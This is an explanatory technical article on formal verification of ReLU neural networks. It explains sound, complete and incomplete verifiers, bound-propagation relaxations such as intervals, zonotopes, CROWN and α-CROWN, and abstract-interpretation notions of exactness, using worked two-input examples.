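# Complete and incomplete neural network verifiers, and when an abstraction is precise enough to decide

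## What a verifier is asked, and what makes it complete

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a network behaves as required on every input in some region. Testing checks one input at a time, and a region usually contains infinitely many, so a network can pass any number of tests and still fail on an untested input. A complete verifier can in principle settle every question in its class, while an incomplete one may have to return "unknown".

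Verifiers that replace the network with a simpler approximation normally count as incomplete. Some of the strongest tools also use such approximations but are called complete because they can refine them as far as necessary. Whether that reasoning holds depends largely on how one defines "complete" and "incomplete."

### Networks and queries

A feed-forward network passes its input through a sequence of layers, with no loops. Each layer multiplies its input vector z by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies an activation function σ to each entry, giving σ(Wz + b). In most of the verification literature, σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(t) = max(0, t). If the input t to a neuron, meaning one entry of a layer, is at least 0, the neuron is active and outputs t. If t is negative, the neuron is inactive and outputs 0.

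Within a small region of inputs, many neurons are always active or always inactive, and each of these behaves like a linear function. A neuron whose input can be both negative and positive within the region is *unstable*. Unstable neurons make verification difficult. If a region has none, the whole network is linear there and verification is easy.

In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) state the general problem as showing that every input x in a set X gives an output f(x) in a set Y of acceptable outputs. The property to be verified needs a mathematical definition. In *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, Albarghouthi (2021) notes that nobody can define recognising a cat mathematically, so verification checks more modest requirements that a good network should meet.

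The most studied of these is local robustness. An image classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an image that the network correctly assigns to class c, and let X be the set of all images whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. The network is robust at x₀ if class c keeps the highest score throughout X. For each rival class j, define F(x) = f_c(x) − f_j(x), which can be computed by adding a linear layer to the end of the network. The network is then robust if, for every rival, F(x) > 0 for all x in X, so a classifier with ten classes has nine such conditions. A *query* consists of a network, a region X and a property of the form F(x) > 0 for all x in X.

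Many other requirements have the same form. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One property it checked was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead.

### Sound, complete and "unknown"

A verifier is *sound* if it never returns "holds" for a property that fails. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is *complete* if it is sound and, given enough time and exact arithmetic, returns "holds" or "violated" for every query in its class. An *incomplete* verifier is sound but may return "unknown" however long it runs.

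| Answer | What it asserts | From a complete verifier | From an incomplete verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | F(x) > 0 for every x in X | Yes | Yes, when its bounds are tight enough |
| Violated | Some x in X has F(x) ≤ 0 | Yes | Only if it also finds such an x |
| Unknown | Nothing about the network | Only when time or memory runs out | Possible on any query |

Complete and incomplete verifiers differ most in what follows from a failed proof. For example, take a small network whose input x ranges over [−1, 1], whose hidden neurons are a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and whose output is F(x) = 1.5 − a − b. Both neurons are unstable. Since a + b = |x|, the lowest value of F is 0.5 and the property F > 0 holds. A quicker way to bound F is to pass intervals through the layers. Both a and b lie in [0, 1], so this method gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. The bound is correct but too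 loose to prove F > 0, because the calculation allows a and b to equal 1 at the same time, which no input can produce.

A sound verifier that uses only this calculation has to answer "unknown", and running it longer would still give −0.5. We can't conclude from the failed proof that the network violates the property, because the approximation may be too imprecise to prove it. If a complete verifier finishes without a proof, the property is false, and the verifier can normally produce an input that violates it.

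Software does not always report the difference clearly. In the framework of Liu and colleagues, a solver that over-approximates the set of outputs may return "violated" for a property that holds, so that answer carries no more information than "unknown". The labels "SAT" and "UNSAT", which verifiers borrow from logic solvers, can also mislead. Verifiers search for a counterexample, so "UNSAT" means that the property holds and "SAT" means that the search found a violation (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

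Definitions of completeness also vary slightly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses the definition from logic, in which a verifier is complete if it recognises every true property as true. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) expresses the same idea in terms of errors, where soundness rules out missed violations and completeness rules out false alarms. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) requires a proof or a counterexample in finite time. These definitions amount to the same thing for a sound verifier that always halts, because if it can prove every true property, its failure to prove one shows that the property is false.

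The two definitions of completeness differ for a verifier that may never halt. Liu and colleagues list termination as a separate requirement. Under their wording, a procedure that kept refining its approximation forever on some query could still count as complete, because it would never return "unknown" or a wrong answer, even though it would never return a right one either. Methods that work by refinement can run forever in this way, so the definition should include the finite-time clause.

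A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach a definite answer only "given sufficient time and computational resource", as *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) puts it, so it can still time out in practice. Completeness is also relative to a class of networks, and a claim of completeness needs to specify that class. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, Henriksen and Lomuscio present VeriNet, a tool that accepts networks with ReLU and with two smooth activation functions, the sigmoid and tanh. They claim completeness for the ReLU networks and only soundness for the rest.

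### Deciding a query and computing exact bounds

"Complete" is also used in a stronger sense, for a verifier that computes the exact minimum of F over X, or the exact set of outputs the network can reach, instead of answering yes or no. Liu and colleagues distinguish several kinds of result, including a counterexample, the largest disturbance under which the property still holds, and the reachable set.

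Exact bounds decide every threshold query. Let m be the minimum of F over X, which exists when F is continuous and X is closed and bounded. Then "F(x) > t for all x in X" is true exactly when m > t. In the example, m is 0.5, so F > 0 and F > 0.4 hold, while F > 0.5 fails at x = 1.

A single query needs much less. If the constant 1.5 in the example is replaced by 2.5, the interval calculation gives a lower bound of 0.5, while the true minimum is 1.5. The bound is as loose as before, but it now proves the property. In general, a lower bound l proves the property for every threshold below l. For thresholds from l up to but not including the true minimum m, the property is true but the bound cannot prove it. For thresholds of m or more, the property is false, which a lower bound cannot show, so the verifier needs a counterexample.

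A verifier can therefore be complete even if it is imprecise on a particular query, but not if the gap between its bound and m is permanent. If its bound stays stuck below m, some threshold lies between the two, and subtracting that threshold from the network's last bias gives a query of the form F > 0 that the verifier will never decide. Conversely, a verifier that decides every threshold query can compute m to any precision by bisection. Katz and colleagues describe the same method for robustness. For one input to one of their aircraft networks, the largest safe perturbation lay between 0.025 and 0.05, and further queries would narrow the range. So the two uses of "complete" are nearly equivalent over the whole class of queries, but can differ greatly on a single query.

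### Why completeness is costly

The standard result on the computational difficulty of verification comes from Katz and colleagues, and people often quote it loosely. They set out to prove NP-completeness for the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one list of linear constraints and produces an output that satisfies another. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. No known method solves them quickly in every case, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

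When this problem is used for verification, the output constraint F(x) ≤ 0 describes failure, so the NP-complete problem is whether a violation exists. Whether the property holds for every input is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. Many papers say that verification itself is NP-complete, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin do for robustness verification of ReLU networks. This imprecision hardly matters for the running time of a complete verifier, since anything that decides one problem decides the other. It does matter for the evidence a verifier can give, because anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network once on that input, but a proof that a property holds may have to be enormously long unless NP and coNP are the same class.

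The hardness proof encodes 3-SAT problems as networks. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each an "or" of three variables or negated variables. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the negation of x is 1 − x, and a clause whose three entries have values q₁, q₂ and q₃ can be computed as 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This equals 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum of these outputs over n clauses equals n exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. A complete verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

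Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in both halves of the original argument, though they did not doubt the theorem. For membership in NP, Katz and colleagues took the offending input itself as the certificate, without showing that one can always write such an input down in a reasonable number of digits. In the hardness half, the trouble is that network inputs are real numbers and need not be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to force each input x close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, for a very small ε. But x = 0.5 makes both terms 0 and passes. (Requiring the sum to equal ε would leave only 0 and 1.)

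In their repaired proof of membership in NP, Sälzer and Lange guess, for each neuron, which linear piece of its activation function is in use. These choices make the network linear and reduce the problem to a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time. The argument covers every piecewise linear activation function. It also yields a polynomial-time method for networks in which the number of neurons with these activations stays below a fixed limit. Limiting the network to a single hidden layer and a single output, however, leaves the problem NP-hard. In the conference version, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), they identify the number of ReLU neurons as the parameter that makes the problem hard.

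n unstable neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, but real queries are often easier than this worst case. The aircraft networks had 300 ReLU neurons each, and Katz and colleagues never had to nest their case distinctions anywhere near 300 deep.

### How abstraction came to mean incomplete

Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, trace the vocabulary to the analysis of ordinary software. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide correctness for every program, so every tool must sacrifice full automation, generality or completeness. Abstract interpretation, which Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, sacrifices completeness. It analyses an *abstraction*, a simpler description that contains every behaviour of the program and possibly others. A property that holds for every behaviour in the abstraction also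 holds for the program, but an alarm may concern a behaviour that the program does not have. Urban and Miné therefore call this kind of analysis "inherently incomplete".

The division carried over to work on neural networks. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver for linear constraints and ReLUs together, with a proof that its rules are sound and complete. Around the same time, other groups encoded networks as mixed-integer linear programs, in which whole-number variables record whether each ReLU is active. Both approaches modelled the network exactly, which made them slow. From 2018 onwards, other papers replaced each activation function with linear bounds and propagated those bounds through the layers, which was much faster but did not guarantee an answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* still sorts the literature roughly this way, listing the solver-based work of 2017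 and 2018 as "claimed to be both sound and complete" and the bound-propagation papers as sound but not necessarily complete.

Textbooks then began to use the type of technique as a synonym for whether the verifier is complete. Albarghouthi devotes one part of his book to constraint-based techniques, which he notes the literature also calls complete verification, and another to abstraction-based techniques, also known as approximate verification. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) likewise classify linear programming and logic solvers as "complete" and abstract interpretation as "incomplete".

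This describes the early tools fairly, but as a definition it conflates how a verifier computes with which answers it can guarantee. Liu and colleagues had separated the two, classifying methods by technique and recording completeness in its own column. Some tools also never fitted the pairing. VeriNet puts linear bounds around ReLUs, as an incomplete method would, but where the bounds are too loose, it splits neurons into cases. Henriksen and Lomuscio claim that it is complete on ReLU networks. Casadio and colleagues remark that whether this kind of repeated bounding and splitting, known as branch and bound, is complete depends on the solver that handles the pieces.

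### The claim about α,β-CROWN

The best-known tool of this mixed kind is α,β-CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier that won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, a paper mainly about using patterns of active and inactive neurons as specifications, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) describe abstraction-based verifiers as fast but inconclusive, liable to miss properties that are true. They add in a footnote that methods such as α,β-CROWN are claimed to be complete even though they rely on abstraction, because a user can make the abstraction "as precise as the original activation function", which makes the method complete again.

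A complete verifier can exist for feed-forward ReLU networks, however long it takes to run. The complexity result of Katz and colleagues, as repaired by Sälzer and Lange, shows that queries about these networks are decidable. In the main text just above the footnote, Geng and colleagues reason that a neural network is a program, so by Rice's theorem any non-trivial property of it is undecidable. If this were right, no verifier could be complete. But Rice's theorem concerns programs in general, including those whose loops may never end, and a feed-forward ReLU network has no loops.

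The footnote's reasoning could be faulty even if its conclusion is true. Geng and colleagues do not explain what to adjust to make the abstraction more precise, whether the adjusting ever ends, or whether it works for activation functions other than the ReLU. It is also unclear what "as precise as" requires. In the two-neuron example, the interval for each neuron was exact, since a and b each take every value from 0 to 1, but the bound on F was still off by 1.

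## How a relaxation replaces an activation function, and where precision is lost

Most methods can represent the affine step of each layer, Wz + b, exactly, so they lose precision only at the activation functions. Intervals are the exception because they also lose precision at the affine steps.

A function with a single unstable ReLU is enough to show both kinds of loss. The larger of two numbers satisfies

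max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

since the ReLU outputs the difference when x₁ is larger and 0 otherwise. Let both inputs range over [0, 1], so that the region X is the unit square. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use the same function on the same square. They carry x₂ forward through a second neuron, which is always active and so leaves it unchanged.

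Suppose a verifier must decide whether the function's output on the square always stays below 1.6, and, as a second query, whether it always stays below 1.2. In the standard form, the verifier checks whether F(x) = 1.6 − max(x₁, x₂) is positive throughout X for the first query, and whether F(x) = 1.2 − max(x₁, x₂) is for the second. Both properties hold because the function's maximum on the square is 1.

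### Affine steps, and why intervals lose precision there

If a layer computes v = Wx + b, an abstraction can keep that equation. Mao and colleagues note that this adds no error, and that every convex relaxation they consider except intervals does it.

Interval bound propagation stores only a lower and an upper bound for each value. It bounds a weighted sum from above by taking the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. If the inputs vary independently, bounds computed this way are exact for a single sum. When two sums share an input, however, intervals don't record how the sums are related, as in the earlier two-neuron example.

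Without the ReLU, the example computes x₂ + (x₁ − x₂), which equals x₁ and never exceeds 1. Interval propagation bounds x₂ and x₁ − x₂ by 1 each and adds the bounds to get 2. With no activation function to relax, the whole error of 1 comes from treating x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as independent. They cannot both equal 1, because x₁ − x₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 0.

With the ReLU restored, x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], the ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], and the sum lies in [0, 2]. An upper bound of 2 is not enough to decide either query.

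The loss compounds with depth, because each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this while dividing a verifier's work between two graphics processors. To reduce communication, they computed some of the bounds inside the network with intervals instead of the verifier's usual, more precise method. A network with two layers of 256 neurons needed no such substitution, and its final bounds matched the originals up to rounding. With four layers, the final bounds were looser by about 2.5 to 5.6, and with six layers by 750 to 792. All of these bounds were still sound, but the six-layer ones would be useless for most queries.

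### Four abstractions of an unstable ReLU

Suppose a ReLU has input z and output y, and the verifier has established that z lies between l and u. If l is negative and u is positive, the verifier treats the neuron as unstable. The graph of y against z has a corner at 0, so no single linear equation describes it. A relaxation replaces the graph with a region of the plane that contains it.

| Abstraction | Outputs y that it allows for an input z in [l, u] | Area of the region | Area when l = −1, u = 1 | Upper bound on max(x₁, x₂) |
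|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0 ≤ y ≤ u | u(u − l) | 2 | 2 |
| Zonotope | uz/(u − l) ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) | −ul | 1 | 1.5 |
| CROWN/DeepPoly | αz ≤ y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with one α from 0 to 1 | (u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Triangle | y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) | −ul/2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The interval relaxation is a rectangle. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) observes that it recovers the exact range of the ReLU's output but keeps no relation between output and input. For instance, it allows an output of u when the input z is l, although the true output there is 0.

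The other three abstractions share an upper line, which joins the ends of the graph at (l, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above this line, and no lower line would be sound over the whole interval.

A zonotope is a set described by a centre plus a number of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own coefficient between −1 and 1. Values that depend on the same input share a coefficient, so the zonotope keeps track of their dependence. At an unstable ReLU, the zonotope gains one new coefficient for the error, so the allowed outputs form a band between two parallel lines. In the example, x₁ = ½ + ½e₁ and x₂ = ½ + ½e₂, with e₁ and e₂ between −1 and 1. The ReLU's input is then ½e₁ − ½e₂, and the relaxation replaces its output with ¼e₁ − ¼e₂ + ¼ + ¼e₃, where e₃ is the new coefficient. Adding x₂ gives ¾ + ¼(e₁ + e₂ + e₃), which lies between 0 and 1.5.

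*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. Any lower slope α from 0 to 1 is sound, because αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. Setting α to u/(u − l) makes the lines parallel, as in the zonotope's band and the earlier Fast-Lin algorithm. According to Baader and colleagues, DeepPoly, which another group published separately, is mathematically identical to CROWN.

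The triangle keeps both extreme lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. It is the smallest convex set that contains the graph, so it lies inside each of the other three regions, and no convex relaxation that treats the neuron by itself can be tighter.

The interval, zonotope and CROWN relaxations cannot be put in a single order of precision. The zonotope's band and the CROWN region with a positive α both extend below y = 0, but the interval does not. For example, intervals prove that ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1 is positive on the unit square, because they bound the ReLU below by 0. The zonotope's lower line falls to −0.5 at z = x₁ − x₂ = −1, so the zonotope alone gives a lower bound of −0.4, which does not prove the property.

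Zhang and colleagues chose α to minimise the region's area, which gives α = 1 when u is at least as large as |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. With l = −1 and u = 3, the interval has area 12, the zonotope's band 3, CROWN's region 2 and the triangle 1.5. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin by finding the largest disturbance against which each method could prove an image classifier robust. The disturbance was 26% larger for CROWN on a seven-layer network for small colour photographs, and 19 to 21% larger on a four-layer network for handwritten digits. CROWN took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as Fast-Lin in these tests.

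Area is only a rough guide to the quality of a bound, though. When l = −1 and u = 1, as in the example, every α gives the same area, but whether a proof succeeds can still depend on α.

### What each abstraction costs

Interval propagation takes the least computation. It needs only a few matrix-vector products per layer, about as much work as running the network a couple of times. CROWN's running time grows as m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons. Multiplying an n × n matrix of coefficients by a layer's weights takes on the order of n³ operations. Bounding layer k takes about k such multiplications, so bounding all m layers takes on the order of m² of them. Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN took about one minute on a single processor core for a network with more than 10,000 neurons.

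The triangle is harder to use because it has two lower constraints per neuron, while CROWN has one. If a verifier rewrites every constraint in terms of the network's inputs, the number of resulting constraints can grow exponentially with depth, as Baader and colleagues note. Verifiers usually avoid this growth by keeping the hidden values as variables and passing all the constraints to a linear-programming solver, but this is still slow. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on small networks, solving a linear program for each neuron took orders of magnitude longer than CROWN.

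The triangle, the zonotope and CROWN all give an upper bound of 1.5 for the maximum on the unit square, so the extra computation does not tighten the bound. This bound proves that the output stays below 1.6, but it is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1.2, so the verifier returns "unknown" for that property even though it is true.

The relaxation reaches 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. There z = 0, so the ReLU outputs 0, but the shared upper line allows 0.5, and x₂ adds 1. In general, the upper line is furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l).

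### Passing linear bounds backwards

CROWN computes its bounds by working backward from the output to the input. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN now uses this procedure to find a lower bound on F.

1. It finds bounds l and u on the input of every ReLU. The simplest way to get tight ones is to run the whole procedure on each neuron as if it were the output, starting with the first layer, whose inputs have known bounds.
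2. It writes F as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer. This is exact.
3. It replaces each ReLU output with a line. If the output has a positive weight in the sum, the lower line gives a valid lower bound on F. If the weight is negative, a larger output makes F smaller, so the verifier has to use the upper line.
4. It substitutes the affine formula for each ReLU input, which expresses the bound in terms of the layer before. This is also exact.
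5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function that never exceeds F anywhere in X.
6. It minimises that function. When X is a box, this means setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lower end and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper end.

For the query about 1.6, F(x) = 1.6 − x₂ − y, where y is the ReLU's output. The weight on y is −1, so step 3 uses the upper line, y ≤ ½z + ½, and gives

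F(x) ≥ 1.1 − x₂ − ½z.

Substituting z = x₁ − x₂ turns this into 1.1 − ½x₁ − ½x₂. Both coefficients are negative, so the minimum is at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the bound is 0.1. This is positive, so the property holds. For the query about 1.2, only the constant changes. It is 0.4 smaller, so the bound is −0.3, while the true minimum of F is 0.2.

The advantage over intervals comes from the substitution in step 4, which combines the −x₂ in F with the +½x₂ from the ReLU's input to give −½x₂ before the verifier plugs in any numeric bounds. Interval propagation plugs in bounds at every layer, so these terms cannot cancel.

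Li and colleagues compare the procedure to backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in training. Both work from the network's output back to its input, updating a set of coefficients at each step, and one pass of either takes about the same time. This similarity lets verifiers run on the graphics processors and software used for training.

### Tuning the lower slopes

Step 3 does not specify the slope α of each lower line. CROWN sets it by the area rule, before computing how the neuron affects the bound. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead treat the slopes as parameters to optimise, a method now called α-CROWN.

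The slope has no effect on the two queries so far, since their bounds use only the upper line. Consider instead the property that the larger of two numbers is never less than their average, with a margin of 0.1 so that the inequality is strict:

G(x) = max(x₁, x₂) − ½(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1 > 0.

The ReLU's output now has a weight of +1, so the verifier replaces it with αz. After the substitution, the bound is

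G(x) ≥ (α − ½)(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1.

Over the unit square, the right-hand side has a minimum of 0.1 − |α − ½|. CROWN's area rule sets α = 1 because u and |l| are equal, and the resulting bound of −0.4 is inconclusive. Setting α = ½ gives a bound of 0.1, the exact minimum of G.

α-CROWN finds such a value by gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes each α a little in the direction that raises the lower bound. If a step takes α outside the range from 0 to 1, the method moves it back to the nearest end. Here the bound for α above ½ is 0.6 − α, so its gradient is −1 and α has to fall. Starting at 1 with steps of 0.1, it reaches ½ after five steps. (Xu and colleagues' printed formula for the lower bound minimises over α, which would select the loosest bound. It should maximise.)

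In a deep network, the search adjusts many slopes together and may not find the best combination. The bound is still sound after every step because any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line, so a verifier can stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

Xu and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that the best choice of slopes in α-CROWN gives the same bound as the linear program over the triangle, provided both use the same values of l and u for every neuron. A linear-programming solver can combine the triangle's two lower constraints in any proportion, and α is the weight on y ≥ z. For example, half of y ≥ 0 plus half of y ≥ z gives y ≥ ½z, the line from α-CROWN.

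α-CROWN can produce a tighter bound than the linear program because it does not have to keep the neuron bounds l and u fixed. A linear program does, since making them variables would stop the problem from being linear. In α-CROWN, l and u for deeper neurons depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so tuning the slopes can tighten them, which tightens every relaxation that uses them. Xu and colleagues plot one case in which the untuned bound started well below the linear program's and overtook it during the optimisation. When they rebuilt the linear program with the improved l and u, its bound was slightly tighter than α-CROWN's. This suggests that the gain over the original linear program came from tighter bounds inside the network. They also found the tuning 10 to 100 times faster than solving a linear program.

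α-CROWN uses a lot of memory because the verifier may need separate slopes for each of the many quantities it bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that these slopes took up more memory than the network's weights when α-CROWN ran as part of a complete verifier.

Tuning α cannot change the answer for the query about 1.2, because the upper bound on the maximum contains no α. The input bounds l and u cannot be tightened either, since the ReLU's input reaches both −1 and 1. The upper bound therefore stays at 1.5 however long α-CROWN runs. Writing the function as a different network would not solve the problem in general. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network for the maximum of two inputs gives exact bounds under the triangle relaxation on every box.

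### Stable neurons and exact bounds

The error disappears when a neuron is stable. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active, and both of CROWN's lines become y = z. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always inactive, and both lines become y = 0. The zonotope and the triangle reduce to the same equations. For an unstable neuron, the largest gap, −ul/(u − l), shrinks to 0 as either l or u approaches 0.

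For an inactive neuron, intervals give y = 0 exactly. For an active one, they give the correct range from l to u but lose the relation y = z.

Suppose the example's inputs are restricted to a smaller region, with x₁ in [0.6, 1] and x₂ in [0, 0.4]. Then x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.2, so the neuron is active. CROWN substitutes y = x₁ − x₂ and gets x₂ + x₁ − x₂ = x₁, which is at most 1, so it proves that the output stays below 1.2. Interval arithmetic adds 0.4 and 1 to get 1.4, and still cannot prove it. If we swap the two ranges, the neuron is inactive, the output is x₂, and both methods give the exact bound of 1.

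When every neuron in a network is stable, each inequality in the backward pass becomes an equation. The linear function that CROWN ends with is then F itself, so its minimum over the box is exact. If the property fails, the corner of the box where the minimum occurs is a counterexample. CROWN therefore decides every query of this kind, even though it is an incomplete method.

To this extent, Geng and colleagues are plainly right that a precise enough abstraction leaves nothing undecided.

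Tighter bounds inside the network can sometimes bring a query closer to this situation. Suppose a neuron's input really ranges from 0.1 to 2, but the verifier has only established that it lies between −0.3 and 2.5. The verifier has to treat the neuron as unstable, and its upper line is too high by as much as 0.27. If α-CROWN raises the lower bound above 0, the verifier can treat the neuron as stable and the error vanishes. This works only for neurons that were already stable. When a neuron's input takes both signs within the region, as x₁ − x₂ does on the unit square, every sound pair of bounds has l < 0 < u, and the neuron can become stable only if the region shrinks.

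## When an abstraction is exact: the theory, and verifiers that track unions of sets

Geng and colleagues base their claim on an abstraction that is "as precise as the original activation function". Abstract interpretation distinguishes several kinds of precision that this phrase could mean. A verifier can have some of them and still be unable to decide a query.

### Abstraction and concretisation

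Cousot and Cousot set out the theory in 1977 for ordinary programs. An analysis first chooses a family of sets that a computer can store and manipulate easily, such as boxes, which have one interval per coordinate, or polytopes. Two maps connect the family to arbitrary sets of points. The concretisation map, conc, takes a stored description to the set of points it describes. The abstraction map, abs, takes a set S to the smallest member of the family that contains S. (Most papers write these maps as γ and α.)

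For example, let S be the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the family consists of boxes, abs(S) is the pair of intervals [0, 1] and [0, 1], which describes the unit square. The square includes (1, 1), which is not in S.

A family of sets may have no smallest member that contains a given set. For example, no polygon is the smallest one containing a disc, because a corner can always be cut off without touching the disc. This problem doesn't arise for ReLU networks when the input region is a polytope, because every set they produce from it is a finite union of polytopes, and the convex hull of such a union (the smallest convex set that contains it) is also a polytope.

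Whether the information lost in an abstraction matters depends on the property. Urban and Miné give the example of an analysis that replaces a program's execution histories with the set of states it can reach at each point. This discards the order of events but still shows exactly whether the program can reach a faulty state. If the analysis then replaces each set of values with an interval, it may fail to prove that a variable never equals 4. Urban and Miné suggest using abstract interpretation as a common theory for neural network verifiers, including those built on logic solvers.

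### Sound, best and exact steps

Let f be one step of a network, such as an affine map or a ReLU layer, and let f# be the verifier's version of it, which works on descriptions instead of points. The table gives three conditions on f#, each of which must hold for every description a.

| Kind of step | Condition | What the new description contains |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | f(conc(a)) ⊆ conc(f#(a)) | Every real output, and possibly other points |
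| Best | f#(a) = abs(f(conc(a))) | Every real output, in the smallest set the family offers |
| Exact | f(conc(a)) = conc(f#(a)) | The real outputs and nothing else |

An exact step is also best, and a best step is also sound. A best step is inexact when no member of the family matches the real outputs.

A layer of ReLUs turns a box into another box, since each interval [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)], but an affine map can rotate a box into something that is not a box. An affine map turns a polytope into another polytope, but a ReLU can turn one into a set that is not convex and therefore not a polytope.

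If every step is exact, so is the whole chain. Suppose that a₀ describes the input region X exactly and that the verifier computes a₁ = f₁#(a₀), a₂ = f₂#(a₁) and so on. Then

conc(a₁) = f₁(conc(a₀)) = f₁(X),

conc(a₂) = f₂(conc(a₁)) = f₂(f₁(X)),

and after the last step the description contains exactly the outputs that the network produces on X. If that step computes F, the property holds precisely when the description contains no value of 0 or below. A verifier whose steps are all exact is therefore complete, provided it always finishes and can check the last description.

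The argument fails for best steps because, if conc(a₁) is larger than f₁(X), the next step must also cover the outputs of points that the network never produces. The two-neuron network F(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is an example with boxes. For x in [−1, 1], its first affine step sends x to (x, −x), and the smallest box around these points is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. The ReLU step and the final sum are both exact on boxes, so every step is the best that boxes allow. Together, the steps still give the same interval calculation as before, with a lower bound of −0.5 when the true minimum is 0.5.

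### Completeness as an equation

In *Making Abstract Interpretations Complete*, Giacobazzi, Ranzato and Scozzari (2000) define completeness by an equation. An abstract step f# is complete for f if

abs(f(S)) = f#(abs(S)) for every set S.

In other words, abstracting the input before applying the step gives the same description as applying f to the real set and abstracting the result. They show that whether any step can achieve this depends only on f and the family of sets. If any f# satisfies the equation, the best step does too, so if the best step fails, no other step will work. Later papers call this property backward completeness, and call an exact step forward complete.

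Neither property implies the other. For example, with boxes as the family, the step that sends x to (x, x) is backward complete but not exact. It is backward complete because, if the smallest and largest members of S are l and u, both sides of the equation give the square [l, u] × [l, u]. It is not exact because the image of [0, 1] is only the diagonal of the unit square, which is not a box.

By contrast, subtraction, which sends (p, q) to p − q, is exact on boxes because their coordinates vary independently, but it is not backward complete. Both points in the set {(0, 0), (1, 1)} have a difference of 0, while the smallest box containing them allows differences from −1 to 1.

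Applying these two steps in turn computes x − x. For x in [0, 1] the true answer is 0, but the analysis returns [−1, 1]. A chain that mixes the two guarantees can therefore lose precision even though each step satisfies one of them. If every step is backward complete, the chain is too, because

abs(f₂(f₁(S))) = f₂#(abs(f₁(S))) = f₂#(f₁#(abs(S))).

This kind of completeness is enough to decide a query when the last description is an interval for F. The equation makes that interval the smallest one containing every value of F on X, so its lower end is the true minimum of F on X.

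The converse is false. A verifier can be complete even if none of its abstract steps satisfies the equation, because it may divide the region and analyse each part again. The equation describes how one function behaves on one family of sets, while a verifier's completeness concerns the answers it eventually gives, so a complete verifier can use an incomplete abstraction.

Giacobazzi and his co-authors also show that, under a continuity condition on f, any family has a smallest enlargement that satisfies the equation. This supports refining an abstraction until it loses no precision, but the enlarged family may require too much computation to be practical. For ReLU networks, a small example shows what kind of sets an exact analysis must add to the polytopes.

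### Why one convex set is not enough for ReLU

In the two-neuron network, the inputs to the neurons are (x, −x) for x in [−1, 1], which form the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The ReLU outputs (u₁, u₂) are (x, 0) when x is positive and (0, −x) when x is negative, so the segment becomes an L-shape that runs from (0, 1) down to the origin and across to (1, 0).

Unlike the segment, the L-shape is not convex. Any convex set that contains (0, 1) and (1, 0) also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), which the network never produces. A family of only convex sets therefore cannot represent this ReLU step exactly, no matter how many inequalities describe each set.

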